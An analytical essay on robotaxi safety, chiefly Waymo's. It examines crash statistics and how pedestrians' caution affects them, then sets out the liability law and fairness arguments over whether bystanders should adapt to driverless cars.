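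People seem to run into the back of Waymos slightly less often than into the back of other vehicles. This is evidence that the cars' braking doesn't constantly surprise the drivers behind them, though it does surprise some. One Waymo was hit after it stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another after it set off, stopped again and put on its hazard lights. Drivers behind a Waymo are bystanders too, and their safety has improved much less than that of pedestrians.

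Fault also doesn't reliably show who had to adapt. A driver who follows too closely is usually to blame for hitting the car in front, even if that car stopped for an odd reason. In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo stopped inside a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light, and the cyclist rode into its side. The cyclist broke the law, but might have got across safely if the car had kept moving.

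### Deaths, missing reports and other companies

Phil Koopman thinks it is too early to say that Waymo's cars reduce deaths. He told The Frisc that it would take 300 million miles with no deaths to be confident that they are at least as good as human drivers. The US has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that drives a given distance without a death could still plausibly have a true rate as high as three deaths over that distance, so it must drive 300 million miles without one to rule out a rate above one per 100 million.

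Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. A man in another car died in a six-car pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, and a motorcyclist died that September after he ran into the back of a turning Waymo and landed in front of another car. Neither crash implies that the Waymo drove badly, but a count that ignores fault includes both. With two deaths, the same reasoning requires about 630 million miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to give a separate figure for deaths.

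Koopman objects to averages more broadly, and expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time because society will demand it, even if that isn't the best way to minimise harm. Judging only by incidents could force a car off the road even though it prevents many more injuries than it causes. But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses while their average was excellent, and that average didn't justify leaving the fault uncorrected.

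Critics also say that Waymo's crashes go unreported. The Frisc found that the company's reports to California omitted both the fatal pile-up and a cyclist's injury in February 2025, although they included a car running over a vacuum cleaner. The cyclist was suing Waymo, alleging that its passengers had opened a door into her path in a bike lane. California's rules at the time required crash reports only from test driving, and Waymo counts most of its driving there as commercial service. These omissions are a good argument for better state rules, but they don't undermine the injury figures, which come from the federal reports, where the cyclist's injury does appear.

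The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports that outsiders regularly check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told the magazine that he couldn't think of anything obvious missing from the crash data.

Waymo's injury figures don't carry over to other companies, so a bystander who has learned to trust its cars has no statistical reason to trust another company's. Tesla removes the description of what happened from its federal crash reports, and China's government publishes no crash data, although Baidu's Apollo Go service has driven more than 118 million driverless miles. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought people might report to the police, but it never published the mileage they needed to calculate a rate.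 In 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

### Safer miles, but more of them

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* reports that city casualty totals haven't fallen, though they might be expected to if robotaxis are so safe. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, a rise of 0.4%. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in 2019 and 109 in 2023.

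These totals can't show much either way, because Waymo does so little of the driving. In 2023 its cars accounted for about one in every 3,700 miles driven on ordinary roads in the Phoenix area. If robotaxis replaced 1% of the driving in San Francisco and had 82% fewer injury crashes, as Waymo reports for its fleet, the city would have about 24 fewer injuries a year. Chance alone can easily change a yearly total of 2,900 by 50.

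David Zipper, a transport journalist, described a more serious problem to Streetsblog NYC. Robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or give up public transport, and enough extra driving could cancel out the benefit of safer cars. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) adds that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

A Waymo has about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, so 100 robotaxi miles add to the total if they replace fewer than 18 miles of human driving, however small the fleet is. Waymo therefore uses the wrong test when it replies that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. Many robotaxi rides probably replace a trip by taxi or private car, and these prevent far more injury crashes than they cause. But a ride that replaces a bus trip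 adds robotaxi miles without taking a car off the road.

The same caution applies to Waymo's announcement in September that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury. Waymo subtracted the injury crashes it counted from the number it expected from human drivers over the same miles, but some of those miles might never have been driven without its cars.

### Careful cars or careful people?

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 100 feet past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four drivers came down the ramp and steered around it. The fifth hit a pickup truck in the adjoining lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

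Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because it covers only ordinary streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The contact rule is fair, since police data on human drivers also leave out cars that nothing touched. But Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* notes that collision counts leave out robotaxis parked in bike lanes. If a cyclist swerves around one and another car hits her, the crash won't count against Waymo because nothing touched the robotaxi.

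The four drivers who got past safely are a bigger problem for anyone trying to interpret the figures. Their care prevented a crash, and we know about them only because the fifth driver had one. A low crash rate could come from a careful car, from careful people around it, or from both. The number of crashes per mile is roughly

$$n \times h \times m$$

where $n$ is the number of encounters with pedestrians per mile, $h$ is the chance that the pedestrian does something dangerous, and $m$ is the chance that the car then fails to avoid her. Waymo's figures imply that the product is 7.5% of what it is for human drivers. If $n$ is the same for both, the car's share of the credit depends on $h$.

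| Pedestrians do something dangerous near a Waymo | Waymo's chance of failing to avoid them, relative to a human driver's |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 15% |
| Equally often | 7.5% |
| Twice as often | 4% |

Waymo's driving is even better than its crash rate suggests if people take advantage of the cars, and somewhat worse if they are warier around them. For wariness to explain the whole reduction, people would have to do dangerous things one-thirteenth as often near a Waymo. People walked more slowly and gave way a little more around a visibly automated test car, but those differences were far smaller. Under the harsh benchmark of 23 expected crashes, people would need to cut their dangerous behavior by about two-thirds, which is still a large change. Under the same benchmark, cyclists would need to cut theirs by only a third, so their caution could explain the entire difference.

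Single-vehicle crashes are good evidence of the car's own skill, because avoiding them doesn't depend on anyone else's caution. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same miles as its cars would have had 54 single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag. Its cars had none. Much of that advantage presumably comes from the cars never being drunk, tired or in a hurry, which should help pedestrians as well.

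Waymo reported 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes at the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, and 93% fewer six months and 100 million miles later. During that time its cars drove more assertively and more people got used to them. If the low rate had depended mainly on people's initial nervousness around the cars, it should have begun to rise. But with only seven crashes in all, a modest rise would be hard to see, and Waymo combines results from every version of its software into one total.

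Near misses would help to separate the two explanations if someone recorded what prevented each crash, such as the Waymo braking or the pedestrian jumping back. Waymo's sensors capture such moments all the time, but a fair comparison also needs data on human-driven cars. A city would therefore do better to film the same crossings itself, both before and after robotaxis arrive.

The same cameras could measure how long people wait at the kerb. Suppose pedestrians wait four seconds on average when the next car has a driver and seven when it is a robotaxi. If they also have fewer near misses with robotaxis, some of that safety comes from the longer wait. If the waits are equal and robotaxis still have fewer near misses, the reason is probably how the robotaxis drive. The two kinds of car would have to be approaching at similar speeds and distances, or the comparison would only measure how each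 one drives.

Detours are harder to detect because a parent who takes her child along another street never appears on camera. Researchers would have to count people on neighbouring streets or ask them about their routes. If enough people changed their route, $n$ would fall, and the street would look safer because they had stopped using it.

Waymo has reached its present injury rate without beacons, gates at street corners or any general training for pedestrians. If people are cautious around its cars, they have mostly learned to be so on their own. The figures therefore don't support the claim that pedestrians must make large adjustments before a driverless car can be safer for them than a human driver.

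## Who does the law say must take care?

Even a car with a very good safety record sometimes hits someone. A court may then have to decide whether the person should have looked or the car should have slowed down. The decision affects who pays and how careful everyone is afterwards. Lawmakers have changed their minds several times about who must take care since machines first came onto the roads.

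### From red flags to jaywalking

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 put almost the whole duty on the operator. A steam engine on a public road needed a crew of at least three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and anyone with a horse could stop the engine by raising a hand. Bystanders hardly had to adapt, but the engines were of little use for fast travel because they had to stay behind a person on foot. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 and freed light vehicles from these rules in 1896.

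In the 1920s, American cities instead put more of the duty to take care on pedestrians, as Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic*. In 1923, some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The industry then promoted rules for pedestrians. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so calling people jaywalkers made it seem backward to cross wherever they liked. Los Angeles restricted downtown pedestrians to crosswalks in 1925, and a national model ordinance of 1928 helped to spread similar rules.

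Kansas City had banned jaywalking by 1912, so car makers didn't invent the offence. Cities might well have restricted pedestrians without any lobbying, because there were so many more cars. But voters in Cincinnati could choose between requiring changes to cars and leaving people to look out for them, and the car industry spent its money on the second option. Streetsblog NYC quotes Norton as saying that Americans now think streets are for cars, "practically the opposite of what they would have said 100 years ago".

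### Getting out to look for a train

Andrew Ng compared driverless cars to trains, and American courts decided long ago how careful people must be around trains. A train going at least 60 miles an hour killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a crossing he knew well. His widow said a railway building had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A jury found in her favour, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver "must stop for the train not the train stop for him", and that he must get out and look if he can't otherwise be sure that no train is near.

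The U.S. Supreme Court retreated from this in 1934. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had stopped, looked and listened, but a line of boxcars blocked his view of the main track. He heard neither a bell nor a whistle, although Illinois law required trains to sound one for the last quarter of a mile before a crossing. He drove on, and a passenger train hit his truck. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that drivers rarely get out to look and that getting out often wouldn't help. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so it could appear while the driver walked back to his seat. Cardozo let a jury decide whether Pokora had been careful enough.

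Holmes's rule made sense for trains, which can't steer and need hundreds of metres to stop. A driverless car can steer and stops in a far shorter distance, so the same argument for making pedestrians do all the waiting is much weaker.

Cardozo's objection applies better to robotaxis. He wrote that standards of care come "from the facts of life", and he distrusted rules "artificially developed, and imposed from without". By that reasoning, a robotaxi company couldn't give pedestrians a legal duty to check a car's light display before crossing just by asking them to check it. A legislature could create such a duty, as city councils did when they banned jaywalking.

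### What the repeals changed

Some places have since softened their jaywalking laws. In 2021 Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking, and in 2024 New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks, though people who do so must still yield to traffic. California's Freedom to Walk Act took effect in January 2023. San Diego Police Department's *Freedom to Walk Act Updates to Vehicle Code* says that officers who detain a pedestrian for jaywalking must be able to explain how she put herself in immediate danger of a collision.

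California has limited when police may stop pedestrians for crossing outside a crosswalk, but it still requires those pedestrians to yield to vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard. The requirement is worded the same in Justia's *2005 California Vehicle Code Sections 21949-21971* (2005) and in the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. Pedestrians are now less likely to get a ticket, but a company whose car hits one can still argue that the pedestrian broke the law.

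### How much her mistake costs her

An injured pedestrian usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take the care a reasonable person would have. The defendant may argue that she was careless too. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, any carelessness on her part defeats her claim. Most places now use comparative fault, which reduces her damages in proportion to her share of the blame, although many American states give her nothing if that share is too large. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. France and the Netherlands come close to this when a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian.

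Suppose an adult pedestrian suffers injuries that a court values at $100,000.

| Rule | She is 20% to blame | She is 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Texas, nothing if she is more than half to blame | $80,000 | $0 |
| California, comparative fault with no cut-off | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Netherlands, normally at least half | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| France, normally everything | $100,000 | $100,000 |

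The French and Dutch rules have exceptions for extreme recklessness and give more protection to people less able to look after themselves. Dutch drivers normally owe full compensation to a child under 14, and France protects people under 16 or over 70 unless they deliberately sought the injury.

Courts have no formula for dividing blame. In 2004 a 13-year-old girl in Scotland got off a school minibus and stepped out from behind it, and a car going about 50 miles an hour hit her. The driver had seen the minibus but hadn't slowed down. The first judge put 90% of the blame on the girl, which left her a tenth of the damages. On the same facts, an appeal court reduced her share of the blame to 70%, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, by three votes to two, which gave her half the damages.

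### When both sides can prevent a crash

Economists look for the combination of precautions with the lowest total cost, including both the cost of taking care and the harm from injuries that still happen. Suppose the expected harm is 100 if nobody takes care. If only the company takes care, for example by slowing its cars near parked vans, it bears a cost of 20 and the harm falls to 30. If only the walker takes care, it costs her 15 and the harm falls to 60. If both take care, the harm falls to 10.

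| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Walker only | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Company only | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Both | 35 | 10 | 45 |

Both should take care, because 45 is the lowest total. Once the company has done its part, the walker can prevent another 20 of harm at a cost of 15. But if her care costs 25, perhaps because she walks with difficulty and the nearest crossing is far away, the total when both take care rises to 55. It is then better for the company alone to take care, at a total of 50.

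In the same example, a careless company can make its demands on pedestrians look reasonable. If the company does nothing, the walker's care prevents 40 of harm instead of 20, so it seems worthwhile even if it costs 25. A court that wants to minimize total cost therefore has to consider what she should have done near a careful car rather than the one that hit her. Better cars also reduce how much care it makes sense to ask of her. If new software cut the harm to 10 without her help, she could prevent at most the remaining 10, so care that costs 15 wouldn't be worthwhile.

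In a 1980 paper, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared how people behave under different liability rules. His reasoning gives these results when the walker's care costs 15, both sides know the law, and damages fully compensate for an injury.

| Rule | Company pays | Walker pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Strict liability, whatever the walker does | 50 | 0 | 50 |
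| Negligence | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Strict liability, but only if the walker took care | 30 | 15 | 45 |

Under a negligence rule, the company takes care to avoid paying damages. The walker then bears any remaining harm, so she takes care too. If the company is strictly liable, but only to careful walkers, she takes care to keep her right to compensation, and the company takes care to reduce what it owes.

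The two rules have the same total cost, but the walker pays 25 under one and 15 under the other, so we can't choose between them on efficiency alone. Shavell also pointed out that under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the remaining 10 of harm, so it has too little reason to limit how much it drives. This matters for robotaxis, whose extra miles can add injuries when they replace bus trips. Strict liability would charge the company for the harm those miles cause.

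The table probably overstates the slight disadvantage of strict liability without any defence. The difference between 50 and 45 rests on the assumption that the walker has no reason to look under this rule. That is doubtful, because people look both ways to avoid injuries such as losing a leg, and hardly ever to protect a future claim for damages.

A court can also require too much care. If the walker's care costs 25 and a court won't compensate her unless she takes it, she will, since she would otherwise bear at least 30 of harm herself. The total then rises from 50 to 55. Holmes's instruction to get out of the truck could waste effort in the same way.

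### What a competent driver may expect

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026. The rules are a global technical regulation, No. 26, and UN Regulation No. 185, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Canada, for instance, still has to put them into its own law. Makers must show that their cars drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human and, according to UN News (2026), must keep monitoring the cars once they are in use.

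A competent and careful driver expects most adults to wait at the kerb but knows that a child may not. The rules leave a lot of room for argument about when a driver can expect someone to wait. According to an agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group still has to discuss the assessment of "competent and careful" driving and interactions with other road users at a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

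An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, was more exact. Adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in lane in slow motorway traffic, it required them to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crossed in plain view at up to five kilometres an hour. That is a brisk walking pace, and a running child can go nearly three times as fast. The figure was defensible on motorways, where pedestrians aren't allowed, but would be far too low for a city street.

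Britain has chosen the same general standard. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The secretary must first consult groups that include representatives of road users, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations, so the full scheme isn't yet in force.

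The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, under which cars should predict hazards, take particular care around children, older adults and disabled people, and behave "in a way other road users understand". That wording makes the maker responsible for ensuring that people can understand what the car is doing, whereas Ng had suggested educating the public. The draft lists no duties for pedestrians.

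The draft also requires cars to follow the Highway Code. The Code tells drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children are more interested in ice cream than in traffic and may run into the road. A company in Britain would therefore find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a child doing so.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving. The department decided against it, partly because companies said nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and partly because it might delay the cars and their benefits. The department also argues that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft therefore says comparisons with human drivers should use people who are sober, attentive and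 law-abiding. Waymo's injury figures compare its cars with all drivers, so they don't show whether the cars would pass this test.

Another draft principle says that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A company whose cars drove faster past people without radio beacons would probably break it, even if total injuries fell. The word "disproportionate" still allows some increase, though, and the draft doesn't say how much.

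A separate British law of 2018 covers compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay the victim, who doesn't need to prove that anyone was negligent. But the insurer can pay less if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the accident, even though operators in Britain have to plan for careless pedestrians.

### Defective cars in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software as a product. Both buyers and bystanders can claim. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

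People can surely expect a car in a city to detect someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so software like Uber's in 2018 would probably count as defective. The directive's preamble says that makers must allow for some foreseeable misuse, such as misuse by inattentive machine operators or children. These are users, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to pedestrians, who are at least as likely to be inattentive or young.

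The maker may pay less, or nothing, if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the maker owes her. Suppose a human driver knocks a woman into the path of a robotaxi, as happened with Cruise in 2023, and a defect then makes the robotaxi drag her along the road. The maker would owe her full compensation for the harm the defect helped to cause, so she wouldn't have to find and sue a driver who had fled. The maker could try to recover some of the money from the driver.

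### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its cars are designed to obey traffic law, except where departing from it would make passengers or other road users safer. A company that sells the cars must have a plan for educating their users. Companies must also support training for first responders, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). These rules place duties on companies and the people who work with or use their cars, not on passers-by.

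The ordinary vehicle code determines what robotaxi companies may expect of pedestrians. Drivers must yield to people in marked or unmarked crosswalks and slow down as necessary. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, a pedestrian may not suddenly step in front of a vehicle that is too close, or needlessly hold up traffic in a crosswalk. Someone who stands in a crosswalk to trap a robotaxi is therefore breaking the law. But under the code, drivers must still take due care for the safety of all pedestrians, including those who have failed to yield. So although a company may expect most people to follow the rules, it can't build a car whose safety depends on their doing so.

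Pedestrians' legal duty to yield could even shrink as cars improve, because it depends on whether a vehicle is an "immediate hazard". At 30 miles an hour, an alert human driver needs about 33 metres to stop and a driverless car about 14. If a woman steps out 20 metres ahead, only the driverless car can stop in time, so a court could reasonably find that only the human-driven car was an immediate hazard. She would be unwise to rely on this, since she can't check the car's brakes or sensors from the kerb.

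Police can now send companies notices about traffic violations. California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the company has 72 hours to pass the officer's notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer believed the car had put someone in danger. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would have to pay a fine and, after enough violations, could lose their licence.

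The DMV has stronger powers. It used to have no formal option short of suspending or revoking a company's permit, but it can now also reduce the number of cars, their hours or the area where they drive. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways in autumn 2026 after they drove through construction zones. Road crews didn't have to change anything, whereas Ng had suggested that they log their work for the cars.

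California has also moved some of the work of dealing with stalled cars back to the companies. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a further penalty for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That allowance is generous, because half an hour is a long time to wait for an ambulance.

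### Cases that ended in settlements

No court appears to have ruled on how much blame a pedestrian should bear when a driverless car hits her. Elaine Herzberg's death could have led to such a ruling, since she was crossing illegally and Uber's software handled jaywalkers badly, but Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB listed Herzberg's conduct among the factors in the crash, but it investigates the causes of accidents and does not apportion liability.

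A motorcyclist's conduct was the main issue in a case that General Motors settled in 2018. Oscar Nilsson said that one of its Cruise test cars had begun to change lanes in San Francisco, then swerved back and knocked him down. The police report blamed him for trying to pass when it wasn't safe. If both accounts were accurate, he had moved into a space that the car seemed to be leaving, and a human driver could also have changed their mind and moved back. A jury might have had to decide how predictable a driverless car has to be, but the case settled first.

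The woman dragged by a Cruise car in 2023 also settled, in May 2024, for what The Frisc describes as a sizable sum. Whatever she had done before the crash, she could not have prevented the dragging, because she was already under the car.

Companies with large fleets probably have more reason to settle than individual drivers, since a ruling against them could affect hundreds of later claims. A settlement pays the victim sooner but gives later victims no precedent to rely on.

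One case about driver assistance did reach a jury. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, which requires the driver to stay alert, hit a parked car in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it. In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla, the rest to the driver, and none to Benavides, who had no reason to expect a car to leave the road there.

The lawsuit over a Waymo door that opened into a San Francisco bike lane is still undecided. Jenifer Hanki, the injured cyclist, says the car had stopped in a no-parking zone and the impact threw her into a second Waymo, which had angled into the lane. On her account she did nothing wrong, so the dispute is about how far a company must guard against its passengers' carelessness when there is no taxi driver to tell them to wait. Early in 2026, her lawyer was still negotiating over which of Waymo's records were trade secrets.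 Under the new European directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown her claim is plausible, but the court must take steps to protect any trade secrets.

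## When is it fair to ask people to adapt to a machine?

A demand on bystanders can be legal but unfair. American cities acted within the law when they banned jaywalking, but people still argue about whether they should have. Philosophers began to consider fairness for driverless cars after test cars started colliding with ordinary traffic in 2015 and 2016. At first they focused mainly on drivers rather than pedestrians.

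### Naughty software and speed limiters

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids expected trouble in mixed traffic, where automated cars and human drivers share the roads, because the two drive differently. Engineers design automated cars to follow the rules strictly and brake gently, whereas people drive just well enough to get where they are going, and often speed or follow too closely. Human drivers therefore have to keep two sets of expectations in mind, for instance about how long the car in front will wait at a junction.

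Nyholm and Smids describe three ways to reduce the mismatch. Engineers can make the cars drive more like people. Makers can keep a person involved in the driving, to deal with situations the software handles badly. Governments can make people drive more like the machines.

Most of the debate had been about making automated cars drive more like people. A consultant to the Dutch infrastructure ministry proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where many drivers break them. The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued that a car that treats every traffic rule as absolute can't coexist with drivers who don't. Nyholm and Smids object that some human habits are bad ones to copy. They argue that neither side should conform to the other's immoral or illegal conduct, and that whichever side behaves better should set the standard. If people speed and automated cars don't, the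 people should slow down. Governments could require speed limiters in ordinary cars, or alcohol locks, which keep a drunk driver from starting the engine.

Some drivers would see a compulsory speed limiter as an attack on their freedom, and a Canadian truck driver went to court arguing that one compromised his fundamental freedoms. Some legal philosophers also think that human dignity partly consists in being able to apply the law to oneself instead of being forced to comply. Nyholm and Smids reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. Drivers would still have many other rules to apply for themselves, and laws that keep people alive protect their dignity too. They add that if automated cars turn out to be much safer, anyone who keeps driving an ordinary car has a duty to take extra precautions. According to *Sven Nyholm*,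 a review by Sand (2020), Nyholm defended compulsory speed regulation again in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020).

This is a good argument for asking drivers to obey the law, since they owe that to other people anyway. It is much weaker for pedestrians. A speeding driver endangers other people, while someone who crosses between junctions mostly endangers herself, although a car that brakes for her may be hit from behind. In Britain she usually isn't breaking any law either. The same principle counts against a robotaxi that drives past someone waiting in a crosswalk. Many human drivers do this too, but it is a habit machines shouldn't copy.

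Keeping a person involved raises a different problem, because nobody has a duty to do something they can't do. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can". Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that it would be unfair to make people take over from an automated car just before a crash, because they can't react fast enough. Nyholm and Smids agree, but point out that other kinds of help may be well within an average driver's ability. A robotaxi has no driver on board, so remote staff help instead. A staff member may be able to handle one car's request for help with a dead traffic light, but not 1,500 such requests at once.

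### For whose sake?

In his book, Nyholm extended the question from cars to robots in general. Durt (2022) sets out the main argument in *Humans and Robots*, a review that shares the book's title. Human minds developed long before there were robots, so they are not well suited to dealing with them, and the mismatch can harm us. For our own sake, we must therefore adapt either the robots to our minds or our minds to the robots. Nyholm suggests that in some interactions it may be morally appropriate for people, rather than robots, to adapt, as Morales (2023) reports in *A Review of Humans and Robots*.

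Durt accepts the conclusion but thinks the details matter as soon as we ask how people should adapt. People may only need to learn what a particular robot can and can't do, and may not have to become more like robots. This makes adaptation sound much less threatening. A pedestrian who knows that a delivery robot will stop for her has adapted in Durt's sense, and she has lost nothing by it. But she may have to learn different habits for each company's machines, and relearn them after a software update.

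The phrase "for our sake" is also misleading, because it implies that the people who adapt are the ones who benefit. The owner of a speed-limited car benefits from the machine she adapts to, but a pedestrian who makes way for a robot delivering someone else's lunch does not. A person can reasonably put up with a lot of inconvenience to use a machine she has chosen, but imposing the same inconvenience on her for a machine that someone else chose requires a better reason.

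### Who controls the crossing?

Another group of researchers extended the three strategies to pedestrians and cyclists and found all of them unsatisfactory. Designers who program cars to break the rules that people usually break are in effect changing the law, which is a job for elected legislators. A judge can make a human driver justify crossing a solid line to avoid a collision afterwards, but a designer who programs cars to cross solid lines makes that decision in advance for a whole fleet. Making pedestrians more predictable, for instance with a wearable device that buzzes when they take a risk, threatens their freedom and privacy. Putting the driver back in charge defeats much of the purpose of automation.

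The researchers propose asking instead who should control which part of the traffic system. They borrow the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons. A soldier who approves each strike may have only nominal control if he has seconds to decide and little information. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into two conditions in 2018. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant people's reasons, such as their plans and values. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it well enough and to know that she is morally responsible for what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to hold the steering wheel, so an engineer can have this kind of control over a self-driving car years after she wrote its software.

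To show how this might work at a zebra crossing, the researchers rank four groups from lowest to highest: pedestrians and cyclists, people in the vehicles, the vehicles' designers, and road authorities and lawmakers. The system responds to the lowest group whose wishes are compatible with those of the groups above it. If a woman is crossing lawfully, the car stops for her, even if its passenger would rather keep going. If a man stands in the crossing just to hold up the car, his wishes no longer count and the passenger can decide what to do, such as sounding the horn or steering carefully around him. The passenger still can't choose to hit him, because the law protects him as well.

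This would have helped the woman whom two men trapped in her robotaxi in San Francisco. But the car would need to distinguish those men from someone who has stopped in the road because he feels faint. The researchers acknowledge that machines can't yet recognise people's reasons this well, and hope that clever street design can partly make up for this.

A more serious weakness of the ranking is that pedestrians come first only while they are acting lawfully, so a change in the law can take away their priority without any change in the cars. If a legislature required pedestrians to carry radio beacons, a woman who left hers at home would be breaking the law, and the system could favour the passenger over her. The proposal therefore shows how to share control under fair laws, but it gives no way to judge which laws are fair to pedestrians.

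The tracing condition is more useful because it exposes control that is only nominal. When a remote worker in Michigan told a Waymo in Austin that a stopped school bus had no active signals, a person made the decision. Whether that was meaningful control depends on what the worker could see, how long the worker had to answer and how well Waymo had explained the consequences of a mistake. The condition also counts against relying on pedestrians, who usually know very little about a car's software. The researchers expect that sharing control more widely would mean teaching pedestrians about automated traffic, and they accept this. Their position is close to Andrew Ng's, although they would give pedestrians some say over the cars in return.

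### Building the world around the machine

A company or city can also change the surroundings and leave people's habits alone. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping. In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work successfully. A dishwasher is a simple machine that can't stand at a sink as a person does, but it cleans plates well inside a box that suits it. Floridi warns that, as we envelop more of the world, we may end up adjusting to our machines because that is the easiest way to make them work. People do most of the adjusting because they are more flexible than machines.

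Engineers have long known how much a robot depends on its surroundings. In Robohub's *Caring for robots*, a retired robotics professor says that designers "do not build single machines, but a whole infrastructure".

A dishwasher's owner chose to have it, and nobody else wanted to use the space inside. Streets already have other uses. Some changes made for machines hardly affect those uses, such as Ng's proposal that road crews log their work for self-driving cars. Others improve them, as when a city repairs broken pavements that stop both delivery robots and wheelchairs. Gates at street corners, however, would take the street away from people who now use it.

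Small changes can also lead to larger ones. If a city fences off one busy road, a company can start selling a car that copes badly with pedestrians, and the car's owners will then want a fence along the next road. So far this hasn't happened with robotaxis. Waymo expanded from Chandler to San Francisco by improving its cars, which is good evidence that a company doesn't need fences to expand. But a competitor with worse software would still have a reason to ask for fences.

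### What can a company fairly say?

The most obvious reason to ask people to adapt is that it could save lives, but this should count only the lives saved by the adaptation itself, not those the car saves anyway. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance. Waymo estimates that its cars would injure about seven over the same distance, and the comparison least favorable to Waymo puts the number at about 30. Even if pedestrians adapted perfectly, they could prevent only those remaining injuries. Preventing seven injuries is a good reason to ask everyone for a moment's attention, but a poor reason to ask a whole city to give up crossing the road freely.

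Defenders of adaptation also point out that people have always adapted to new transport. That history shows that people can adapt, but not that they were treated fairly. Early motor cars had no way of detecting pedestrians, so people had to watch out for the cars and their drivers. A driverless car is supposed to monitor every direction all the time, which weakens the case for making people watch out for it.

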